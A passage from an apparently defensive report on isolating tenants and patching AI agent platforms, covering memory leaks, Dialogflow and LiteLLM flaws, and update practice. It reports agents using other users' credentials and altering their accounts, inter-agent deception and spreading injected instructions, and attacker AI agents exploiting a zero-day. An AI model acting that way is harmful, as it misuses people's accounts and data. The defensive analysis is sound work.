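The timing of the filter also affects the quality of the results. Some databases pick a fixed number of best matches and then remove those the user isn't allowed to read. In a large shared index, other tenants' passages can fill the list. In Arceo and Narsing's test, such a search found all the right passages in an index of 100 but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

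### Memory that mixes users

Agent memory usually works like a search index and has the same problem. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account, while the memory product Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same storage and separates them with filters. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which separate stores, an ownership filter, and an ownership check on the retrieved text could each block leaks between users.

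Filters cannot keep tenants or their agents apart if even one path to the data lacks them. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a product called AgentMemory failed a test of separation between users. According to a later bug report, one of the product's search functions did not filter by agent.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied what happens when such a leak contains a password. They filled a shared memory with 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned another user's credential among its top five notes. But the agents used these credentials in at most three of 60 runs with the original notes.

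The results were much worse when the researchers replaced the user's own credential with another person's and worded the note as if it were the user's. Seven models each used the wrong credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. This was a stress test, but the situation could easily arise when a user has never signed in to an app that a colleague uses.

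Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 comparable runs to one. Misuse largely returned when the name was wrong, so the name should come from the verified sign-in. Only giving each user a separate store removed the exposure itself, and So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer behind access control. A platform can avoid most of the danger by keeping passwords out of agent memory and storing them where a credential proxy can use them.

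### One edit permission, many agents

In *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), the data-security company Varonis reported a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots and voice agents. Developers could add their own Python code to an agent's workflow using a feature called Code Blocks. Within a project, all agents with Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment managed by Google.

Code in that environment could change the software that ran every agent's Code Blocks, so anyone with permission to edit one agent's workflow could take control of the other agents. The attacker could read those agents' conversations, send them to an outside server and make the agents ask users for passwords. The environment also had open internet access and could reach the metadata service, although the credentials there had few rights.

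The attack required an edit permission, so the likely attacker was an insider or someone who had stolen a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack did not cross from one Google customer to another, but a company that ran chatbots for several clients in one project would have lost the separation between those clients. A separate project for each client would have contained the attack.

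Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. The flaw received no CVE number, so a customer who tracks only CVEs would have missed it. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson who said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that "No customer action is required."

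Varonis, however, says that both it and Google recommend reviewing past workflow updates. The two statements are compatible because Google installed the fix on its own servers, but customers may still want to know whether someone used the flaw before then. Customers should look for updates from unusual accounts, addresses or times. The absence of known attacks is only modestly reassuring because Google's logs did not record the change to the shared environment.

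Dialogflow CX had a similar problem before. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how developers with permission to edit one agent's webhooks could gain rights over resources across the whole project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025. In both cases, a permission that appeared to cover one agent extended to everything that agent's environment or service account could reach.

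### Separating the agents of one tenant

If a company's support agent and finance agent share a key, a stranger who manipulates the support agent may gain the finance agent's powers. Shared memory carries a similar risk. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, secrets and memory, even when one company owns all the agents.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examines Agentverse, a cloud platform where developers host agents. All agents in a developer's account share the account's secrets. The paper also lists the lack of container-level isolation between agents as a serious gap. Agentverse already gives each agent a cryptographic identity, which the agent must prove before it can use its mailbox. The platform could require the same proof before giving an agent access to secrets.

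The audit covered about 204 documented API operations in early 2026. It describes how Agentverse manages secrets but does not demonstrate a theft, and the platform may have changed since. If secrets are account-wide, operators can put agents with different rights in separate accounts or keep the most valuable secrets in a credential proxy outside the platform.

Unit 42 found that the default roles created by the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore let any agent read or alter the memory of every other agent in the same AWS account, and start those agents too. Reading or altering a memory required its identifier, but the same roles let an attacker download other agents' container images, and the researchers found an identifier in one. AWS responded that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Operators who deployed agents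 with the toolkit have to replace the roles themselves.

Separate identities keep agents apart only if the platform checks them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a memory service called MemClaw with four groups of six agents, all belonging to one tenant. When an agent used a memory's identifier to request it, the service identified the agent but checked only its tenant, so the agent could read another group's memories. After a fix the next day, all 36 repeated attempts failed.

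MemClaw's search also returned other groups' memories in 72 of 164 tests, although a separate experiment found no such leak in 80 searches. Operators should therefore test search and direct access separately. For direct access, *memorywire* (2026) describes a server that checks that a memory's identifier belongs to the agent before changing the memory. The server returns the same error whichever check fails, so a caller who guesses identifiers cannot learn from the errors which ones exist.

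Agents that work together still need to exchange information, but each should treat the others' messages as untrusted because the sender may have read planted text and passed it on. Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"), reports that one AI bot deceived another and nearly compromised a Google code repository. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which harmful instructions spread more readily between agents with shared memory than between agents with separate memories. Agents can still influence each other with memory disabled, since *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files.

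The platform should attach the sender's verified identity to every message and restrict which agents may start which others. When one agent hands work to another, the original user's limits should still apply. If a message states that a manager has approved a refund, the payment tool should check the approval record instead of relying on the message.

For shared work, the operator can create a memory area that contains only what every participating agent may read, and record which agent wrote each entry. In one of Margalit and colleagues' tests, MemClaw recorded the correct author for all 200 entries. Such records would help an operator find everything that a compromised agent wrote.

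### Why a used sandbox should not go to another tenant

To clean a sandbox, the platform has to find everything the previous tenant's code left behind, including temporary files, background processes, saved credentials and altered programs. A missed file may let the next tenant read the previous tenant's data, and a missed program could send the next tenant's data to the previous tenant.

Cleaning a used sandbox also relies on an environment that hostile code may have changed. In Varonis' demonstration, the attacker could restore the agent's original Code Block, so the configuration looked normal while the altered software kept running. Building a new sandbox from a known image avoids this uncertainty.

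The platform has to delete attached storage as well, or at least never attach it to another tenant's sandbox. In Agyn, described by Benkovich and Valkov, the storage volume outlives the pod so that the next message in a conversation can continue the earlier work. This is convenient for one user, but the volume may contain private files and harmful programs. The platform should also revoke the old sandbox's credentials. None of this helps if the attacker has already escaped to the host. The operator then has to replace the host too.

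### A test with two dummy tenants

An operator can check most of these boundaries on a test copy of the platform:

1. Create tenants A and B, each with two agents and an ordinary user account. Do not use administrator keys, which may have legitimate access to both.
2. Put a harmless record in every store that B uses, including its database, documents, memory, queue, secrets and logs. Give each record a different random marker, so that a leaked marker reveals which store it came from.
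3. Sign in as A and request B's records by identifier. Then search for their wording, since a search by meaning may not match a random marker. Repeat both with B's name in any tenant field that the caller can edit.
4. Ask A's agents for B's information, and have them run tasks on similar topics.
5. Send identical requests from both tenants at the same time to test the caches and workers. Then start a session for A immediately after one for B ends, and look for leftover files.
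6. Search everything A received or stored for B's markers, including retrieved passages, memory, files and logs. The agent's final answer is not enough, because an agent may retrieve a record without mentioning it.
7. Confirm that B can still find its own records. A broken search that returns nothing would otherwise appear perfectly secure.
8. Swap the tenants and repeat the test, then run it between the two agents of one tenant.

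Published tests suggest some refinements. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) planted private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and traced whether they reached the user's own memory or another user's. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) measures leaks through prompts, database credentials and shared logs separately, because a system that blocks one kind of leak may still allow the others. Where agents can modify accounts, the operator should also compare B's accounts before and after the test. In So and colleagues' experiments, 29 runs passed the official task check while using another person's account.

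Any marker that crosses the boundary shows that isolation has failed. A clean result is weaker evidence. Margalit and colleagues calculated that finding no leaks in 80 searches is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to 4.6%. Repeating the same request adds little if the server always runs the same check, so the operator should test more routes instead. The operator should also repeat the test after every upgrade or change in permissions.

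## Finding, testing and installing patches

Before patching a flaw, an operator has to learn that it exists and find everywhere the affected software runs. On an agent platform, that means checking the control server, the AI gateway, the tool servers and plug-ins, the sandbox images, and the kernels of the hosts and microVMs. Different developers release these components on different schedules, and some change without anyone deciding to update them. For example, the command that starts a tool server may download the newest version of its package each time it runs.

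### Knowing what runs and which flaws affect it

An inventory should record each component's exact version, where it came from, who can reach it, which credentials it holds and who is responsible for updating it. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, suggests testing this by asking whether anyone could list the systems that used a component like LiteLLM, and the keys that would have to change, if it were compromised tomorrow. The inventory should include copies that teams installed on their own. According to Shriki, LiteLLM is in about a third of cloud environments.

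The inventory also has to cover the libraries inside each program. The Starlette flaw affected LiteLLM operators who may never have heard of Starlette. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the libraries in a program or image, lets an operator search for such a library in seconds. A list generated from the finished image is best, because the source code may not show which versions the installer chose.

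Operators should follow each project's own security advisories, a general database such as OSV, and the KEV catalog. Searching only for CVE numbers can miss advisories. When a flaw in MONAI Label, a server for labeling medical scans, received a CVE number in November, the project's advisory still listed none, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

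A patched version may not stay safe for long. On 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a feed of new vulnerabilities, listed a critical LiteLLM flaw that lets unauthenticated callers read files (CVE-2026-145672). The developers fixed it in versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. An operator who upgraded to 1.84.3 to close the Host header bypass therefore has to upgrade again.

### How soon attackers arrive

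Four cases from 2026 show how much the time between a fix and the first attack can vary:

| Software | Fixed version available | First recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Not by 26 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Flowise | September 2025 | More than six months later |
| LiteLLM's MCP endpoint | April 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Not by 21 November 2026 | September 2026 |

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents in a visual editor. Users can share a workflow publicly so that anyone can run it without signing in. The endpoint that ran shared workflows also accepted a replacement workflow from the caller and executed any Python code it contained on the server (CVE-2026-33017). The advisory appeared on 17 March at 20:05 UTC. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig, records the first attack on Sysdig's decoys at 16:04 the next day, just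 under 20 hours later. By 20:55 an attacker was copying environment variables, where Langflow installations often keep provider keys and database passwords.

Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub at the time and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory last modified 11 minutes after publication, already includes a complete working demonstration, so the attackers would have needed little further work. The 20 hours are an upper limit, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory appeared and could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

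Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities. The median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. The median covers only exploited vulnerabilities, so it does not mean that every flaw needs a same-day response. But Sysdig puts the typical time to install a patch at about 20 days, 24 times as long as the Langflow attackers needed.

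Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, had a flaw in how it read tool-server connection settings that let a caller with an API token run JavaScript code on the Flowise server (CVE-2025-59528, CVSS 10.0). SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* reports that version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw in September 2025 and that the security company VulnCheck first saw attackers use it more than six months later. An operator who patched weekly would have had about 26 chances to install the fix in that time. VulnCheck counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the internet but could not tell how many were still vulnerable. The first attacks all came from one IP address, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*.

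CISA can add a flaw to the KEV catalog long after attackers start exploiting it. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette among the additions of 2 September. Wiz had seen an attack on LiteLLM's MCP endpoint on 7 July, 57 days before the listing. Federal agencies had until 16 September to address the Starlette flaw. CISA listed other flaws faster, adding Langflow's within nine days of the advisory. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) describes a LiteLLM database flaw (CVE-2026-42208) that attackers exploited within days of its disclosure in late April. It was in the catalog by 11 May. A listing is a good reason to patch quickly, but operators should not wait for one before patching.

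In the MONAI Label case, the attacker found the flaw before the developers knew about it. MONAI Label runs without sign-in by default, as several agent platforms do, though it is not an agent platform itself. The attacker gave a team of AI agents a list of university servers and the goal of gaining shell access. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents failed against a database and a graphics server before they reached MONAI Label. About 11 minutes after they began mapping the application, they found an upload feature that let them write files outside its folder. They gained full control of the server in a later session.

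The campaign began on 8 September. The developers added a fix to the source code 41 days later, on 19 October, but on 21 November ordinary operators still had no fixed version to install. During that month, anyone who followed the source code could study the fix. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 23 November, with a deadline of 26 November.

### What an emergency route must achieve

If an operator installs patches once a week and advisories appear at random times, the wait until the next window is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 168 hours and averages 84 hours. The chance that the window falls within 20 hours after the advisory is 20/168, or about 12%. If the operator needs eight hours to test the patch first, the window has to fall between 8 and 20 hours after the advisory, and the chance drops to 12/168, or about 7%.

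Under the same assumptions, even a daily patch window would come soon enough only half the time (12/24). Operators therefore need a way to install urgent patches without waiting for a scheduled window.

Office hours are another obstacle. If a team works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, an advisory published between Friday at 17:00 and Sunday at 13:00 leaves it no working time in the next 20 hours. That window covers 44 of the week's 168 hours, or 26%, though the share of advisories published in it is probably lower because developers tend to publish on working days. Weekday advisories can also leave little time. The Langflow advisory appeared on a Tuesday evening in Europe, so a team in Berlin that started work at 9:00 the next morning had about eight hours before the first attack.

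An emergency route therefore needs automatic alerts that reach someone at any hour, and that person needs the authority to act without a meeting. They should first cut off access to the vulnerable part, for example by blocking one endpoint at the proxy or taking the control interface off the internet. This takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so it needs little testing. If the alert arrives within an hour and the block is in place an hour later, the exposure ends 18 hours before an attack like the one on Langflow. The operator can then test the patch properly and install it the same day. Langflow operators needed the block anyway, because no stable version with a fix existed for at least nine days.

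Using this route for every advisory would exhaust the people on call. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the agency attributed the change partly to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time before attacks. CISA encourages other organizations to adopt similar rules.

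For an agent platform, a reasonable ranking looks like this:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Callers without an account can run commands or read secrets, and strangers can reach the interface | Block access within hours, patch the same day |
| The same harm, but the attacker needs an ordinary account or has to plant text for an agent | Patch within three days, or the same day if registration is open |
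| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the operator's installation is reachable | Treat as the first row, whatever the score |
| Anything else | Next weekly window |

The ranking depends on the inventory as much as on the CVSS score. The same flaw belongs in the first row for an internet-facing gateway, but perhaps in the last row for a test copy that has no credentials and accepts connections from only one laptop.

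### When the update is the attack

Installing every update automatically and immediately can expose operators to malicious releases. Attackers have exploited that policy against LiteLLM's users twice in 2026. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the March attackers stole an upload token through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. They then uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The developers responded by rebuilding their release process with isolated builds, stricter approval and signed images.

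In October, attackers published modified code through the rebuilt release process. They already had a token from the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. Wang explains that the process could take source code only from that organization, so the attackers used the token to remove the limit. They then pointed the process to a modified copy in an organization with a nearly identical name. The official process built version 1.107.0 from that copy, signed it and published it.

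The pressure to patch quickly had made the attack easier. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in the company's office has to approve each release. That week the developers had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attackers had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway.

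LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. On the Docker registries, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images until 14:20. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

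A program that checked PyPI for updates once a day, at a random time, had a 7% chance of installing the package (104 of 1,440 minutes), while one that checked every hour was certain to install it. Operators who had already pinned their version were safe, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

### Pinning, signatures and a short delay

Pinning restricts an installation to one exact version. A version number is a weak pin because whoever controls the registry may be able to replace what it refers to. A cryptographic hash of the package, or a container image's digest, is stronger. Pins should cover the main program, every library and all tool servers, including those whose startup command would otherwise download the newest version.

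A signature shows who built a package. Checking it would catch a package uploaded by an attacker who stole only an upload token, as in March, because that attacker cannot produce the official signature. The check would not have caught the October release, which the official process signed. Some projects also publish a provenance record of how a package was built. In October, such a record would have helped only if it named the organization the source code came from and the operator compared that name with the real one.

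A short delay before installing updates covers this gap. LiteLLM's developers noticed the bad October release about 80 minutes after publishing it, so an operator who waited even one day would have avoided it. Three days is a sensible delay for routine updates because it also covers most weekends. With a weekly window, updates then reach the platform 3 to 10 days after release, or 6.5 days on average. Security companies scan new packages whether or not they plan to use them, so they could still catch a bad release if every operator waited, although fewer people would be looking.

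Three days is far too long for a flaw like Langflow's, so security fixes need an exception. An attacker could abuse the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. Before skipping the delay, the operator should therefore:

1. Find an advisory that names both the flaw and the fixed version, and confirm it in a second place. A release note alone is not enough, because whoever controls the release also writes the note.
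2. Choose the fix for the release line already in use, if there is one. An operator on LiteLLM 1.104.7 can move to 1.104.8 without taking on two newer lines of features.
3. Check the signature and compare the new package with the old one. A small fix should not add files that run automatically or new libraries.
4. Start the new version on a test machine that has only dummy credentials, and watch which addresses it contacts.
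5. Pin the version that passed, and install exactly that.

With preparation, most of this takes less than an hour, and blocking the vulnerable route protects the platform in the meantime. Egress rules on the gateway add protection if the checks fail. The October malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, and a gateway allowed to contact only its model providers could not have reached that domain.

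### Testing whether the fix works

Operators usually test whether a new version breaks anything, but they also need to test whether it fixes the flaw. Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix for CVE-2026-33017, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. The developers' own advisory listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version, which was not out yet. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in the code of 1.8.2. They then ran the public demonstration of the attack against both the Python package and the Docker image, and it still worked. After they told Langflow's developers, the GitHub database was corrected. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended using a nightly build in which the attack failed until 1.9.0 came out.

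Most operators lack the skills to repeat this for every patch, but they can compare the developers' advisory with the databases and treat any disagreement as a warning. Operators who run public demonstration code should use an isolated copy of the platform without real credentials, because the code may contain malware.

A fix can also work as intended but be too narrow. Langflow's developers had fixed an earlier flaw by requiring sign-in on one route that executed Python code. The route for shared workflows led to the same kind of execution, but it could not require sign-in because it was meant for sharing. After the March flaw, the developers had to fix public workflows again in version 1.9.2, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309* entry describes the same pattern in Langflow's file storage. An earlier patch checked file names in one part of an upload request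 but not in another, and the underlying storage code accepted whatever it received.

STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* follows the pattern through successive versions of LiteLLM. The security company was preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest whose rules gave the attacker an ordinary user's key. Its researchers found a way to run commands on the gateway, lost it to a patch and found another, several times within weeks:

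| LiteLLM version | What the attack relied on | How the developers closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83.7 | Users could change their own role | A check on the role field |
| 1.83.10 | An invitation link gave out the invited person's key without sign-in | A check on the session behind the link |
| 1.83.14 | A user could make the gateway reveal its master key through a logging setting | A check when the gateway stores the setting |

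The first two attacks began with the same gap, which the researchers found by reading an earlier patch. The patch stopped users from giving a new key access to administrators' routes, but it checked only the field meant for that purpose. The gateway also read a similar list from the key's free-form metadata field. When the developers stopped users from changing their own role, they left this gap open, and the researchers used it to reach the invitation feature instead.

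The third attack shows the same problem with secrets. LiteLLM's settings can refer to an environment variable by name, and the gateway fills in the value later. In April the developers blocked such references in users' requests to models. Two weeks later the researchers found that a user could still store one in a key's logging settings. STAR Labs concludes that the check belonged where the gateway stores settings, because the code that fills in the values was scattered across the program.

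The contest used a build called 1.83.14-stable.patch.3, which did not contain the fix for the third attack, although the developers had already added it to the source code. STAR Labs could not register in time and demonstrated the attack on its own copy. Its account is still credible because Obsidian Security independently reported the role flaw and the developers' fixes match the attacks.

In the spring, STAR Labs found that an AI model searching the code could identify single flaws within minutes, but people still had to combine them. By September, the agents that attacked MONAI Label were combining steps themselves, using the file-writing flaw to plant a program and a training feature to start it.

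After installing a narrow fix, an operator should therefore expect more fixes to follow. The role tests described earlier are a practical way to look for related gaps, especially if the tester tries the forbidden change through every field and route that might accept it. Watching the project's releases closely for the next few weeks also helps. STAR Labs' timeline shows a new LiteLLM version every 4 to 14 days that spring.

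### Updating beneath running agents

Restarting an ordinary web server interrupts requests that last seconds. An agent may have been working for hours, and a careless restart can lose its work or make it repeat an action. An orderly update goes like this:

1. Stop new tasks. The platform pauses schedules and other triggers and keeps incoming work in a queue.
2. Let running tasks finish, up to a fixed deadline.
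3. Save the state of any task still running at the deadline, including the conversation, the working folder and a record of completed tool calls. Then stop the agent and revoke its token.
4. Back up the database and note the digest of the current image.
5. Replace the image on one server, run a few test tasks, and then update the rest.
6. Resume the saved tasks with new tokens and release the queue.

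Operators have to set the deadline explicitly. By default, Kubernetes kills a pod 30 seconds after signalling it to stop, which is too soon for most agents. For a routine update, the deadline can be several hours. In an emergency it may be a few minutes, because losing work does less harm than a stolen master key.

A task that stops in the middle of a tool call is the hardest to resume. If the agent had just sent a refund request to a payment service, the platform may have no record of whether the refund went through. The platform should give each such request a unique identifier and store it before sending the request. After the restart, the platform can use the identifier to check whether the service has already handled the request. If the service cannot provide this information, a person should check before the agent tries again.

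How much an operator has to stop to install a patch depends on where the agents run. Agents that run under Paperclip's process adapter usually have to stop when the server does. Agents in separate sandboxes can keep working while the operator replaces the control server, as long as they retry failed calls to it. To patch the sandbox image, the operator can start new sessions from the new image and let old sessions end. If sessions are limited to an hour, the last one on the old image ends within an hour of the change. Pre-warmed sandboxes and snapshots also contain the old software, so the operator has to discard them. Patching the host's kernel normally requires moving or stopping everything on the machine, then restarting the machine.

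Operators should plan a rollback as carefully as the update. A new version may change the database so that the old version cannot read it, in which case rolling back requires the database backup as well as the old image. Restoring the backup loses any changes made since it was taken, including revocations of keys and approvals, which the operator has to reapply. Rolling back also reopens the flaw, so the operator should first restore the network block and keep it until a working patch is in place.

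### Proving that the new version is running

Vulnerable code can remain in use after an installation command succeeds. A Python program keeps running the code it loaded at startup, so a gateway can still use the vulnerable version after the new files are on disk. One of several copies behind a load balancer may have failed to update. A forgotten test server may still run the old image with real keys.

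The operator should check the version of each running process and compare the digest of each running container with the approved one. For kernels, the operator should check which version the machine has booted, since a newer one may be installed but not yet running. The inventory should record the results and the time of each check. An external scan can then look for copies of the software that are missing from the inventory.

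Installing the version that an advisory lists as fixed doesn't help if the advisory is wrong, as happened with Langflow 1.8.2. For flaws patched through the emergency route, the operator should also confirm that the vulnerable behavior is gone before removing the network block. The operator can do this by sending a harmless request that the old version accepted and the new version should refuse.

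### Who patches what on a hosted platform

When a provider runs the platform, it takes over part of this work, but rarely all of it. A typical division looks like this:

| Component | Operator's own servers | Managed Kubernetes | Platform hosted by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical machines and hypervisor | Operator | Cloud provider | Provider |
| Host operating system and kernel | Operator | Cloud provider supplies updates, operator often schedules them | Provider |
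| Control server and AI gateway | Operator | Operator | Provider |
| Sandbox runtime | Operator | Depends on the cloud | Provider |
| Sandbox images | Operator | Operator | Provider for its own, customer for images it supplies |
| Tool servers and plug-ins | Operator | Operator | Whoever added them |
| Agents' roles, settings and keys | Operator | Operator | Customer |

Companies most often misunderstand the middle column. A company may assume that its cloud provider updates the machines that run its agents, even though the provider only offers the update and waits for someone to accept it. On Amazon's service, customers also have to patch the sandbox runtime themselves.

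Customers of a hosted platform cannot check a digest or run their own scan, so they depend on what the provider tells them. CVE feeds omit flaws that a provider fixes without a CVE number, as Google did with Dialogflow. A provider's patch also does not change the customer's own settings, such as the default roles from Amazon's AgentCore toolkit.

The contract should therefore specify how quickly the provider fixes critical flaws, how soon it informs customers, and whether it will tell them if someone used a flaw against them. It should also name who updates each component in the table. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA's June directive requires US federal agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, though it does not bind those companies directly.

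## Weaknesses that remain after a patch

Installing the right version closes the flaw that an advisory describes, but an attacker may have other ways in. A residual weakness is a way to attack the platform that still works after the operator has installed the relevant patch. There are five kinds:

| Kind | Why the patch leaves it in place | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature that runs code | The developers want it to work | Turn it off, or limit who can use it and what it can reach |
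| Unsafe setting | Upgrades keep the operator's configuration | Change the setting |
| Access that an intruder already has | The patch does not delete the intruder's accounts and programs or cancel copied secrets | Rebuild the server, revoke keys and replace secrets |
| Flaw with no fix | No patched version exists, or the operator cannot get it | Compensating controls until a fix arrives |
| Prompt injection | The model reads instructions and data as the same text | Limit what a manipulated agent can do |

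A compensating control, such as blocking a vulnerable route at a proxy, limits the harm from a weakness that the operator has not removed.

These kinds of weakness can combine. For example, if a LiteLLM gateway still uses the example key, that unsafe setting gives strangers access to features that the developers meant only for administrators.

### Two LiteLLM features that patches leave alone

Obsidian Security showed that an administrator of a fully patched LiteLLM gateway can still run commands on the gateway's machine by registering a tool server. LiteLLM accepts only commands on a fixed list, but a permitted program can start other programs, so the list does not stop an administrator from running commands that are not on it.

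Operators who need only a few tools can run each tool server as a separate service and have the gateway connect to it over the network. They can then block the registration routes at a proxy and open them only when adding a tool.

The second feature is the pass-through route, which forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. LiteLLM does not check whether that address belongs to the company's internal network or to the metadata service. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could use the route to read the gateway machine's cloud credentials. According to The Hacker News, requiring a session token at the metadata service did not prevent this, because LiteLLM can forward the necessary headers. The feature has no CVE number and no fix. Wiz accepts that it arguably works as intended, since LiteLLM's developers treat administrators as trusted.

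The Hacker News found no report of anyone using a pass-through route this way against a real gateway, but attackers do try to get the same credentials through other features. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 16 requests that gave the metadata service's address in place of a model provider's, so that a vulnerable gateway would contact the metadata service.

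The egress rules described earlier can block the gateway from reaching the metadata service and internal machines it does not need. If the gateway needs its machine's cloud role to call models, the role should allow only those calls.

### The dispute over CVE-2026-59821

LiteLLM lets administrators submit Python code to filter requests. Before version 1.82.0-stable, it checked this code for dangerous content on the test route but not when an administrator deployed it (CVE-2026-59821). Shriki treats the flaw as root-level code execution, while LiteLLM's developers rate its severity 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker needs a privileged account.

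That requirement alone cannot explain the low score. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* entry also assumes an administrator's account, yet Red Hat and NVD both score the flaw 7.2. The scores come from different versions of CVSS, so they are not exactly comparable, but the main disagreement is about harm. The developers rated the impact on the gateway's data and operation as low, while Red Hat rated it as high because the submitted code can read every secret available to the gateway's process. Red Hat's assessment is more convincing, since a gateway's main purpose is to hold valuable keys.

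The developers also concede part of Wiz's argument. According to their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), a gateway without a master key could treat any caller as an administrator. In its 9 July assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) record, CISA lists no known exploitation and a partial technical impact, and judges the attack unsuitable for automation. That last judgment holds only for gateways with a secret key, because a script can easily try the example key on thousands of gateways.

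In the developers' view, an operator can leave the patch until the next weekly window, provided that every administrator is trustworthy. The operator has to ensure this by setting a secret master key and reviewing the list of administrators. In Wiz's view, the operator should treat a gateway with a missing or example key as open to remote code execution by anyone who can reach it. Such a gateway needs a new key immediately, and the operator should assume that someone has already broken in.

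On both views, therefore, the first step is to test the key. If the key is sound, the patch barely changes what administrators can do, because they can still run commands by registering a tool server.

LiteLLM's policy excludes setup mistakes, so the developers have no reason to publish an advisory about a missing key if they don't regard it as a vulnerability. A scanner that only compares version numbers with advisories will report a fully patched gateway as safe even if its key is "sk-1234". The version of the policy published with LiteLLM's bug bounty offers $500 to $1,500 for ways to get in without an account, but lists no reward for finding ways that signed-in users can gain extra rights. Researchers therefore have less reason to look for the second type of flaw, and a lack of reports is only weak evidence that there are none.

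### Settings that survive an upgrade

An upgrade normally replaces the program but keeps the configuration and database so that operators do not lose their work. Safer defaults may therefore apply only to new installations. Some upgrades leave the unsafe default in place even for new installations, as with Bifrost's optional sign-in.

An operator can find many of these settings by starting an empty copy of the new version and comparing its configuration with that of the upgraded platform. Someone on the team should be able to explain each difference. The comparison misses settings whose default is unsafe, so the operator also needs to check by hand the settings for sign-in, registration, the master key, the network interfaces that accept connections, trusted proxies and permitted host names. For Paperclip, Layani advises operators to set registration explicitly, according to how exposed the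 server is.

### Flaws with no fix

Sometimes an attack begins before the developers release a patch, as with MONAI Label. The developers may also have abandoned the software, or may regard the behavior as intended.

LiteLLM's developers recently began distributing fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing the patch and advisory. They argue that attackers can use a public patch to work out an exploit before users have had time to upgrade. The early release protects operators with access to the registry, but others keep running the flawed version in the meantime and do not know which route to block. They can rely only on general measures already in place, such as a private network, limited egress and few administrators.

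Once an operator knows about a flaw, a good compensating control has four properties:

- It works outside the flawed component. For CVE-2026-59821, the developers suggested limiting the filter routes to trusted administrators. But in the affected versions, another flaw let ordinary users reach administrators' routes, so a block at a separate proxy is safer than LiteLLM's own roles.
- It covers every path to the flaw. LiteLLM's filters have one route for creating them and another for updating them, and the operator has to block both.
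- The operator has tested it by sending a request that it should refuse.
- It has an end date or a condition for removal. Otherwise, someone may remove it too early because they no longer know why it is there.

### Why updates do not remove prompt injection

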